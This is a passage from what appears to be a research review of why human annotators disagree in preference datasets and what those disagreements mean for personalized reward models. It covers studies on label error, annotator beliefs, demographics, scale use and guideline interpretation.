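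The table compares these numbers with the published ones and adds two variants. The published figure for agreement between two annotators comes from Stiennon and colleagues and covers all annotators, while the other published figures cover the five annotators with the most labels.

| | Two annotators agree | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Match with the majority |
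|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 72–73% | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| 16% error, five judges per pair | 73% | 58% | 18% | 85% |
| 16% error, half the pairs with three judges and half with five | 73% | 49% | 29% | 85% |
| No error on 40% of pairs, 30% error on the rest, five judges | 75% | 50% | 26% | 85% |

The simplest version gets the agreement and the majority match about right, but it predicts too many disputed pairs and too few with strong dissent. It assumes that all five people judged every pair, which is unlikely because most training comparisons went to a single annotator. Dong and colleagues list 179,000 samples for TL;DR, which is the size of the whole public release, as the copy in Baselight's *OpenAI Summarization Corpus* shows. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, each record holds one annotator's label on one pair, so 179,000 can't be the number of pairs that all five judged.

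With three judges, one dissenter casts a third of the votes, enough to count as strong dissent. If half the shared pairs had three judges and half had five, identical tastes would produce nearly the published figures. This mix is only an illustration, but it shows how much the percentages depend on the number of judges.

The assumption of equal error on all pairs is also wrong. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Uneven difficulty can produce the published pattern even with five judges on every pair (see the last row), so we can't tell from the mismatch in the simplest version how many people judged each pair. Differences in care could explain why some of the five match the majority more often than others.

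Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model. This fits the error explanation, because annotators who share everyone's tastes but make more mistakes would still give useful labels. But the same could be true of annotators whose tastes differed only a little.

None of this shows that the annotators had identical tastes. Five people who never make mistakes, but who each disagree with the common answer on their own 16% of pairs, would produce the same numbers as the simplest version. A perfect personalized model could then reach 100% accuracy instead of 84%.

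Park and colleagues' result also suggests that error isn't the whole explanation, since personalizing a model would gain almost nothing if the annotators differed only in random mistakes. At least one of T, G and H must differ between the five annotators, unless the gain comes from the mix of pairs each person saw. Their tastes could still be identical if they read the guidelines differently.

### Tastes that a dataset hides

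A small gain does not show that people have no tastes of their own. Suppose half of all annotators always want broad summaries and the other half brief ones, but this matters for only 5 pairs in 100. On the other 95, everyone has the same answer, and all annotators err 16% of the time.

A single model can reach 84% on the 95 ordinary pairs. On the other five, its prediction can match only one group's preference, so it predicts that group's labels 84% of the time and the other group's 16% of the time, an average of 50%. Its overall accuracy is 82.3%, and a perfect personalized model would raise that by 1.7 points to 84%. If the same people judged a dataset where their difference mattered for 60 pairs in 100, the gain would be about 20 points.

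The size of the gain therefore depends on which pairs the researchers chose as well as on the people. In the first dataset, someone who gave 46 labels would have about two on pairs where the difference matters, far too few to learn from. A method could fail there even if everyone's tastes were perfectly stable. Still, those few pairs could be where personalization most helps the people whose preferences the single model gets wrong.

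Real datasets leave out some of these pairs on purpose. For TL;DR, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summary had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to limit the effect of length on quality. An annotator who liked one-line summaries, or very detailed ones, had little chance to show it. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a broader practice of removing, or giving less weight to, items on which annotators disagree a lot. This makes the data cleaner for training a single reward model, but it can also remove the items that distinguish one person's taste from another's.

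### Reliability and validity

Psychologists call a measurement reliable if it gives similar results when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A label can be reliable without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Someone who always reads it as "informative" may give the same labels every time, but those labels would still be a poor guide to which responses they find supportive.

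Held-out accuracy is evidence that an annotator's labels are reliable. The training and test labels come from the same person, doing the same task under the same instructions, so if that person misreads the instructions, the error affects both sets in the same way. The more consistently the annotator applies the misreading, the better the model predicts their labels.

OpenAI's own check for changes over time has a similar limit. Stiennon and colleagues worried about "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria annotators use. In most batches they included comparisons between summaries from one of their models and human-written ones, and tracked how often annotators preferred each. The rate stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the group's standards were stable, although individual changes could have canceled out. The check can't show whether those standards came from the annotators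 or from their training.

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what they actually choose. The last is the most relevant to personalization, if "actually choose" refers to choices made for the person's own purposes. A random split of one annotator's labels tests none of the four directly, since it doesn't even require the person to judge the same pair again.

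Validity also depends on what the labels are for. OpenAI wanted labels that matched its researchers' judgment, so labels from an annotator who set their own taste aside were valid for that purpose. They are less valid as a record of what that annotator would want from a summary. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude from this kind of ambiguity that personalization may be the right response when annotators disagree because their values differ, but that researchers should improve the question when annotators disagree because they read it differently.

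## Rating habits and personal beliefs in annotators' labels

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether annotator IDs make a model more accurate on three language-understanding datasets. For MNLI, paid workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions. A few workers wrote most of the questions, and one of them wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, with and without the worker's ID in front of each example. The ID raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 53.6% to 55.3%, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

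The correct answer to a science question doesn't depend on the writer's tastes, so the model must have learned something about how each worker writes, perhaps how they phrase right and wrong answers.

Models also had trouble with workers they had not seen in training. When the researchers tested on groups of five such workers, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. For the most productive workers, moving some of a worker's examples from the test set into the training set raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points on both question datasets, so those examples weren't simply harder. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on people who contributed nothing to the training data. This is only partly possible for a personalized reward model, because it needs at least a few labels from each person it serves.

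These workers wrote examples rather than judging responses, so the study provides no evidence about what annotators like. It is still a warning about how readily a model learns personal habits that help it predict.

### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

To find out whether a label reflects a belief, researchers have to measure the belief separately. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) did this in *Annotators with Attitudes* with 641 paid US participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 short posts. Five posts contained swearwords, five used African American English (AAE) and five expressed anti-Black prejudice. The researchers asked for participants' own perceptions and gave no definition of offensiveness. Participants then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes, including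 an established scale for racist beliefs.

The table gives correlations between some of these measures and each person's average rating for a type of post. A dash means the researchers reported no significant relationship.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated as racist | AAE posts, rated as racist | Vulgar posts, rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
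| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

With a correlation of −0.57, racist beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings of the anti-Black posts, which is a lot for a questionnaire. The correlation with a single rating would be weaker, because averaging over five posts removes some noise.

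Traditionalists rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than other people did, but the vulgar posts as more offensive. A habit of giving low scores can't explain this pattern, since it would lower a person's ratings of all three kinds of post. This is good evidence that these labels reflect what the report has called a value.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Participants answered the questionnaires right after rating the posts, so someone who had just called a prejudiced post harmless may have adjusted their answers to match. The researchers also chose posts on which they expected these attitudes to matter. In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six ratings per post and only one question per attitude. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist and less offensive, and conservatives rated AAE posts as more racist.

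How strongly annotators' beliefs show in their labels depends on the item. With the same people and the same questionnaire, racist beliefs correlated at −0.57 with ratings of one set of posts and at 0.09 with ratings of another. An annotator comparing two summaries of a post about a wedding dress has little occasion to express a view on race or free speech, so their TL;DR labels could reflect almost nothing of even their firm convictions.

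### A separate output for each annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. It uses one language model shared across all annotators and a small output layer for each. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which had been labeled as hate speech or not by a pool of 18 annotators, with about three labels per post.

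The usual approach trains a model on the majority vote for each post. Davani and colleagues instead trained a model to predict all 18 labels and took the majority of its predictions. The result matched the actual majority votes better, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags; 100 is perfect.) They suggest that majority votes are inconsistent training data because different people vote on different posts. Two posts with the same slur can get opposite labels if one went to three strict annotators and the other to three lenient ones.

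On a second dataset, in which 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts, the new method did better on two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, although the ranges of the two methods still largely overlapped.

Davani and colleagues write that annotators' systematic disagreements often reflect their biases and values, and they cite studies of activists and of people with experience of gang violence as support. Their own experiment doesn't test this claim, because an output layer can learn that an annotator flags every post with a swearword whether the annotator objects to swearing or is just trying to finish the task quickly.

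### Demographics or the individual

If annotators' labels came mainly from experiences they share with people of the same age or gender, then knowing an annotator's age or gender should help predict their labels. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added a layer to Davani and colleagues' model that all annotators of the same gender share, and did the same for age, education and sexual orientation. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States, about 22 each. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random.

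The real groups were no better than the random ones. For men, the F1 score was 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with gender groups and 67.6 with shuffled groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. None of the differences was statistically significant for any of the four characteristics.

The title refers to the mistake of inferring something about an individual from an average for a group. White annotators may label AAE as toxic more often on average, even though many of them don't. The test was also demanding for demographics, because demographic information had to improve a model that had already learned from each person's own labels.

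In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and from the text plus the annotator's ID.

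For new texts labeled by annotators in the training data, demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks, but the annotator's ID improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics made almost no difference. This is odd, because a real connection between, say, age and offensiveness ratings should help most when the model has no earlier labels from the annotator.

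The researchers found the reason by comparing annotators with common and unique profiles. The offensiveness data include 17 college-educated white women in their fifties but only one college-educated Black man in his sixties. Demographics helped the model a good deal with annotators who had a unique profile, but not consistently with those who shared a profile with many others. The model was apparently using the unique profiles as IDs for individual annotators. Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgments more strongly.

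They cite a conflicting 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographics improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse than using the text alone, but leave open whether the data or the type of model explains the difference.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied the question with regression instead of a language model, using four datasets of ratings for hate speech, toxicity and offensiveness. Their regression gives each annotator and each text a baseline, then estimates what the characteristics of annotators and texts add. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no annotator characteristic had a reliable effect of its own. An earlier analysis of one of these two datasets had found demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues suspect that these disappeared because of the annotator baselines. Without such baselines, a few habitually strict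 annotators in a small group can make it look as if the groups differ.

Some combinations of annotator and text characteristics did affect ratings. The number of hateful words in a comment had a greater effect on offensiveness ratings the older the annotator was. Maurer and colleagues also report that annotators' attitudes played a strong role across their analyses, but the patterns varied considerably between datasets. This fits Sap and colleagues' finding that a belief affected ratings of one kind of post but hardly affected ratings of another.

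An annotator's individual labeling pattern could be very stable even if demographics don't explain it. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained each decision in writing. A classifier correctly identified which annotator had produced a label and explanation 57% of the time from a single example, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 examples by the same person. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

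The annotators had distinct writing styles. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the annotators' names among the four explanations of each item, 5,000 times over, the differences in style became much smaller than the real ones. One annotator writes longer explanations, another uses more words like "might" and chooses "neutral" most often, and a third chooses "contradiction" most often. But such habits can make a person almost perfectly recognizable without revealing anything they want from a language model. Chen and colleagues define their goal as imitating an annotator's past behavior, which they distinguish from satisfying the annotator.

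### High and low scorers

Part of the ID's advantage over demographics in these rating studies may come from scale use, which is a person's habit of scoring high or low, or of spreading or bunching scores, regardless of content. If an annotator usually gives a 4 out of 5, a model can use the ID to predict their ratings fairly well even without the text.

Raj measured scale use on PRISM by fitting a line for each person:

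score = slope × reward + offset + error

The reward comes from a single model that Raj trained on many participants' choices. The offset is a person's baseline, and the slope is how many slider points they add for each extra unit of reward. Suppose response A has a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. Someone with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70 rates A at 80 and B at 75. Someone with a slope of 15 and an offset of 40 rates A at 70 and B at 55.

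With few scores per person, a separate line fits a lot of noise. PEBS, Raj's method, therefore pulls each person's slope and offset toward the population mean. The estimate keeps a fraction of its distance from the mean equal to

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the variance of the error in this person's estimate. For offsets on PRISM, τ² is about 116, which means that people's baselines differ with a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point slider. V is roughly 552 divided by the number of scores. For an annotator with 46 scores, the fraction is 0.91, and for one with only six it is 0.56. If both have an estimated offset 20 points above the mean, the method credits the first with 18 of those points and the second with 11.

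One common line for all 1,394 participants had a root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, of 25.5 points on their held-out scores. Using a separate line for each participant, without the pull toward the mean, reduced the error to 23.7 points. PEBS reduced it to 23.3 points, 8.58% below the common line's error.

PEBS didn't improve the prediction of which response a person would score higher. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both with the common line and with the personal ones. This follows from subtracting one predicted score from the other:

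(slope × r(A) + offset) − (slope × r(B) + offset) = slope × (r(A) − r(B))

The offset cancels when the two scores are compared. A positive slope can change the size of the gap between them but not which is higher, so both annotators in the example put A first. A negative slope would reverse the order. One participant had a slightly negative slope, but the measured accuracy was still the same.

Most of the 8.58% reduction in error comes from the offsets. When Raj personalized only the offsets, the error fell by 7.46%. Personalizing offsets requires only each person's average score, so it reduced the error even with the rewards shuffled so that they bore no relation to the responses. Adding personal slopes reduced the error by about one more percentage point, but this further reduction required rewards that were related to the responses.

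When researchers evaluate personalization by error on slider scores, a method can look good mainly because it has learned which annotators score high. This advantage disappears when they evaluate it on choices between two responses, so differences in annotators' scoring baselines can't explain why Park and colleagues predicted the TL;DR annotators' choices better with personal weights.

An offset may not be only a habit. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so some may have given low scores because they asked about subjects the models handled badly, and others because they think poorly of chatbots in general. PluriHarms has 15,000 harm ratings from 100 annotators on 150 prompts, which works out to one rating per annotator for every prompt. Different prompts therefore can't explain why PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on that dataset. However, an annotator who gives low scores throughout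 may sincerely believe that little of what they read is harmful.

The slopes are even harder to interpret. Raj attributes the differences in slope on PRISM mainly to differences in people's values, because they are much larger than the noise in the estimates (a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6). The ratio shows that the differences are real, but they could also come from how widely people habitually spread their scores. Someone could also have a low slope despite using the full slider, because they want things that the common reward model doesn't reward.

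Some of the measured gain also comes from the conversation rather than the person. The gain was 7.55% when Raj predicted people's later scores from their earlier ones, but only 5.88% when the test scores came from conversations the method hadn't seen.

Demographics explained little here too. Raj tested whether the slopes and offsets were related to six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation. After correction for the number of tests, only the relationship between gender and offset remained significant, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

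Statisticians have long had tools for modeling rater effects. In 1960, Georg Rasch modeled a test answer as the result of the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and later versions add a term for each examiner's severity. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each item's true label together with each observer's error rates. Their method assumes that a true label exists, so it treats an annotator with unusual tastes as error-prone.

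### Disagreement as signal

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who want models to serve people with different values, object to treating disagreement as error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that preserving disagreement is an end in itself, or *Selbstzweck* in German. It distinguishes errors, such as misclicks and misread instructions, from legitimate variation, which comes from real ambiguity in the task or from people's subjectivity. It cites a study of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came purely from error.

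The argument is partly about fairness. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, describes majority voting on subjective tasks as a form of discrimination because it silences minority views, and reports that the result typically reflects a Western, white, male perspective. The data of Sap and colleagues show how this could happen with anti-Black posts. If most annotators on a post hold racist beliefs, it may be labeled harmless by majority vote, and the dataset then has no record that anyone objected.

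Xu and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels instead of the majority vote. This is good advice even if much of the disagreement between annotators comes from rating habits, because nobody can separate habits from values in data that contain only the majority vote.

Personalization, though, needs disagreements that reflect different preferences, and ruling out error doesn't guarantee that. Three quarters of the disagreements in those two datasets may have causes other than error, but Xu and colleagues count ambiguity among the legitimate causes. Two annotators who want the same things can disagree about the best response because they understand an unclear prompt differently. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that telling variation from error is still hard in practice.

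Most of the evidence for stable individual patterns comes from annotators' labels or from what they wrote while labeling. Geva and colleagues, Davani and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues all show that a model can use or recognize a person's pattern, but not what that person believes outside the task. Sap and colleagues link ratings of offensive posts to such beliefs, and the attitude effects in Maurer and colleagues' analysis suggest a similar link.

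Choices between responses are closer to what a personalized reward model learns from, but there is less evidence about them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators chose between stories written by a reasoning model and by an ordinary one. In 12 of the 18 combinations of models and criteria analyzed, whether the reasoning model won varied more by annotator than by story pair. Some annotators apparently favored one model's stories across many pairs. A tendency to rate high or low can't explain this, because they were choosing between stories. It looks more like taste than anything in the slider data does. But six of the 18 estimates of variation between pairs were exactly zero, which is often a sign of too little data. Lasting differences in how annotators understood a criterion such as "engagement" would also produce the same pattern.

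PRISM's opening survey does provide information from outside the labels, but Kirk and colleagues found only a weak link between people's survey answers and the reasons they gave for their choices. The survey questions were about general qualities of a response, such as whether it is factual, whereas Sap and colleagues had people rate racist posts and then asked them about racism. Questions that matched the responses more closely might have produced stronger correlations on PRISM, or they might have confirmed that people's stated priorities have little to do with how they choose.

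## Guidelines that annotators read differently

People who agree that answers should be "helpful" can still mean different things by the word, and an annotator has to settle on a meaning before applying it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, breaks preference labeling into steps. The annotator works out what the user is asking for, decides which principles apply and which takes priority if they conflict, and then picks a response, but the dataset records only the response picked.

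Suppose a user writes that their dog has died of kidney failure and that they should have noticed sooner. Response A lists the early signs of the disease and explains why owners often miss them. Response B offers sympathy and little else. The guideline tells annotators to choose the more helpful response. Two annotators, Ines and Tom, have identical tastes, and both would slightly prefer B if their own dog had died. But Ines takes "helpful" to mean informative, and Tom takes it to mean supportive.

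Suppose the responses are equally good (Q = 0) and taste contributes −0.5 to the log-odds of picking A for both Ines and Tom. Ines's reading of the guideline adds 1.5, so her log-odds are 1, a 73% chance of picking A. Tom's reading adds −1, so his are −1.5, an 18% chance. If they were choosing for themselves, without the guideline, each would have a 38% chance of picking A.

A personalized reward model trained on many such pairs would learn to favor facts for Ines and sympathy for Tom. It would predict their next labels well but favor the wrong kind of answer for Ines at home. A single model for both would serve Ines better. A wins about 46% of the time in their combined labels, so that model would slightly favor B, which is what she wants.

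### The same question measuring different things

Psychologists call a question measurement-invariant if people who are alike in the thing it is supposed to measure have the same chance of giving each answer. For a label y, a taste T and an annotator u, this means:

P(y | T, u) = P(y | T) for every u.

When the equation fails, the same question measures different things in different people, which is called measurement non-invariance. Ines and Tom have the same T, but Ines has a 73% chance of picking A and Tom has an 18% chance.

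Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks alone can't detect when annotators interpret guidelines differently from one another. If Ines gave identical labels when retested, that would show that she interprets the guidelines consistently, but not that Tom interprets them differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for differential item functioning, a method that exam designers use to find unfair questions. The designers compare people of equal overall ability and check whether one group still does worse on a particular question. The equivalent for annotators would be to compare people who choose alike on other measures and check whether they apply the word "helpful" differently. Researchers can also ask annotators how they understood the word.

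The labels rarely show how an annotator read the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to which item, and finds only one earlier method, for labeling antisemitism, that required them to. According to *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a single preference label can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Tom might have picked B because it was kind, because it was shorter, or because he thinks a chatbot shouldn't discuss veterinary medicine.

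### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

Researchers can decide whether they want annotators' own readings. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive ones, under which they apply a rule someone else wrote. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

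| Question | Further guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning agreement at the chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The figures for the own-view group imply that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, because most of the labels were the same. The observed 73.9% is therefore only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

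Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, but asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not. The posts that divided the short-definition group didn't differ systematically from those that divided the own-view group. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views.

Annotators for preference datasets often get a criterion and little else. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions to define "helpfulness" and "harmfulness". Anthropic's guidelines were therefore closer to the short definition than to the detailed rules.

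What an annotator ID represents depends on the kind of guideline the annotator followed. If researchers asked annotators for their own views, lasting differences between IDs may reflect beliefs and tastes, mixed with rating habits and mistakes. Röttger and colleagues note that real differences are hard to tell from errors in this case because the guideline specifies no right answer. If researchers asked annotators to apply a rule, they should treat disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap. An ID then represents how one person misapplies the rule and fills its gaps, and a personalized reward model would learn to reproduce both.

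TL;DR's annotators mostly applied rules, working from a list of criteria and receiving corrections from researchers. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were asked for their own views. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that its 3,603 annotators were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences".

People asked for their own opinion of a response may not have a strong, lasting one. That may be one reason Eldagla and colleagues found no usable personal patterns in either of these datasets.

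### Whose judgment the question asks for

An annotator also has to decide on whose behalf to judge. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that researchers give annotators, often without saying so. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, a role suggested by questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" They may supply evidence about facts or about what their community thinks, as when researchers ask whether most people would find a response offensive. Or they may represent the public, with some authority of their own to decide what a system should be able to say.

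The same person may label a response differently depending on which role they take. Someone who enjoys crude jokes may know that the company forbids them, believe that most people dislike them, and think that a public chatbot shouldn't tell them. Labels based on any of these judgments would be honest but would mislead a model trained to predict which jokes this person likes. None of Coyne's roles is a customer choosing something for their own use, although a respondent in a preference poll comes close.

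Even "Which response do you prefer?" doesn't specify the role in which annotators should answer. Coyne suggests that it can be an invitation to decide how the system should behave, not a request for evidence. Two annotators with the same tastes could answer differently if one is thinking of themselves and the other of the public.

### Principles that conflict or don't apply

Buyl and colleagues call the room that guidelines leave to annotators "discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges, and they tried to measure it. They used 21 principles from an earlier project, including being helpful, avoiding harm and protecting free speech. For each pair of responses, GPT-4o judged separately for every principle which response followed it better, or whether neither did. The results sort the pairs into three kinds:

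- consensus, where at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other;
- conflict, where at least two principles favor different responses;
- indifference, where no principle favors either response.

They applied this to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of safety comparisons. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. On the rest there was either consensus or indifference, and where there was indifference, the principles gave an annotator no reason to choose one response over the other.

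Human labels also went against the consensus in 28.9% of the cases that had one on HH-RLHF, and in 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these labels arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The researchers chose the 21 principles themselves because neither dataset came with a complete list, so the annotators weren't breaking rules they had worked under. The consensus is also GPT-4o's reading of the principles. As an annotator, GPT-4o went against it less than 1% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 9% and 16% of cases on HH-RLHF. Some of the human disagreement may therefore come from people and GPT-4o reading the same principle differently.

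When principles conflict, annotators' choices show which one takes priority. Buyl and colleagues estimated a weight for each principle using the Bradley-Terry model, comparing principles instead of responses. On HH-RLHF, no principle took priority every time, but the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, obeying the user and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data about harmlessness.

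These rankings don't show how individual annotators differ, because Buyl and colleagues pooled all the human labels in each dataset as if one annotator had made them. Ranking the principles for each person would take a lot of data. If conflicts between principles were as common in Community Alignment as in those datasets, a participant with 225 comparisons would have about 34 to 45 pairs with any conflict from which to rank 21 principles.

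PKU-SafeRLHF shows how much the ranking of principles depends on the criterion, because it has separate labels for which response is preferred in general, which is more helpful, and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles using each set of labels. Compared with the ranking from the general labels, 26% of pairs of principles swapped places in the helpfulness ranking and 32% in the safety ranking. An annotator who understood "better" as "safer" could therefore appear to have different values from a colleague who understood it as "more helpful".

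Reward models can learn such a ranking of principles from labels alone. Two models that the researchers trained on HH-RLHF ordered only 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labels. With enough data, a personalized reward model could presumably also learn one annotator's ranking, whether it reflected the annotator's values or a guess about what "harmless" was supposed to cover.

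### Ten sources of disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the disputed responses themselves. Xu and colleagues cite this study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 as evidence that most disagreement isn't error. In MultiPref, four annotators chose between two responses, and their preferences diverged on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, and preferences diverged on 24% of pairs. The researchers left out pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories.

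| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims about what the model can't do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
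| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because one disagreement can have several sources.

About a fifth of the disagreements involve an underspecified task. In one example, the user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a server, and in the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Two annotators who want the same thing from a chatbot can disagree here because they interpret the user's request differently.

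Style is a more common source of disagreement, and length is the most common of all. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Zhang and colleagues attribute disagreements about style to individual taste. This is plausible, especially for a recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", but the labels can't confirm it. An annotator who gives the long answer a low score for helpfulness may dislike long answers, or may think "helpful" means quick to use.

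The percentages are also best treated as rough, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text, not from reasons that annotators gave. Three researchers who categorized the same pairs independently agreed moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). They also categorized only disputed pairs. If the responses in undisputed pairs differ in length just as often, length explains less of the disagreement than it appears to in the table. Personalization would also need the same annotator to choose the shorter response repeatedly, and a count of causes can't show whether that happened.

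### Experiments that change the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, held participants' goals fixed and changed only the wording. They taught all the participants the same scoring system for a simple game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid, then showed them pairs of short paths. Some paths collect more points along the way, while others are better decisions because they lead toward the destination.

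Three groups of nine people compared paths. The first group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?", the second chose the path with "better immediate outcomes", and the third chose the path that "reflects better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly but significantly toward the path that collected more points (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to choose that way. This is weak evidence from very few people, but the result resembles the case of Ines and Tom, since people with the same goals chose differently when asked different questions.

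The researchers didn't always predict correctly how people would read a question. In a version of the game with random events, they asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where the vehicle would end up. Instead, people shifted significantly toward judging the quality of the decisions.

Training had a much stronger effect than wording. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to choose by one of the two standards and had them practice with feedback, their choices moved clearly toward that standard (p < 0.01). People trained to count points also applied that standard in a new game with a different scoring system, but people trained to judge decisions did not carry theirs over. A rule learned in paid training can therefore persist from one task to the next, as a personal taste would, at least within a study.

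### Experiments that change the screen

Labels can change even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All of them read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

| Layout | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
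|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. They also cite an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second.

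These effects are less worrying for annotator IDs. If everyone who works on a dataset sees the same screens, the layout shifts all their labels together and makes IDs differ only if some people react to it more than others. Kern and colleagues can't test whether some do, because each annotator saw only one layout. Their models predicted labels from other layouts about as well as labels from the layout they were trained on, so the layout may mainly have changed how readily people applied a label. A general readiness to apply labels would cancel out when annotators choose between two responses, just as a habit of giving high scores does.

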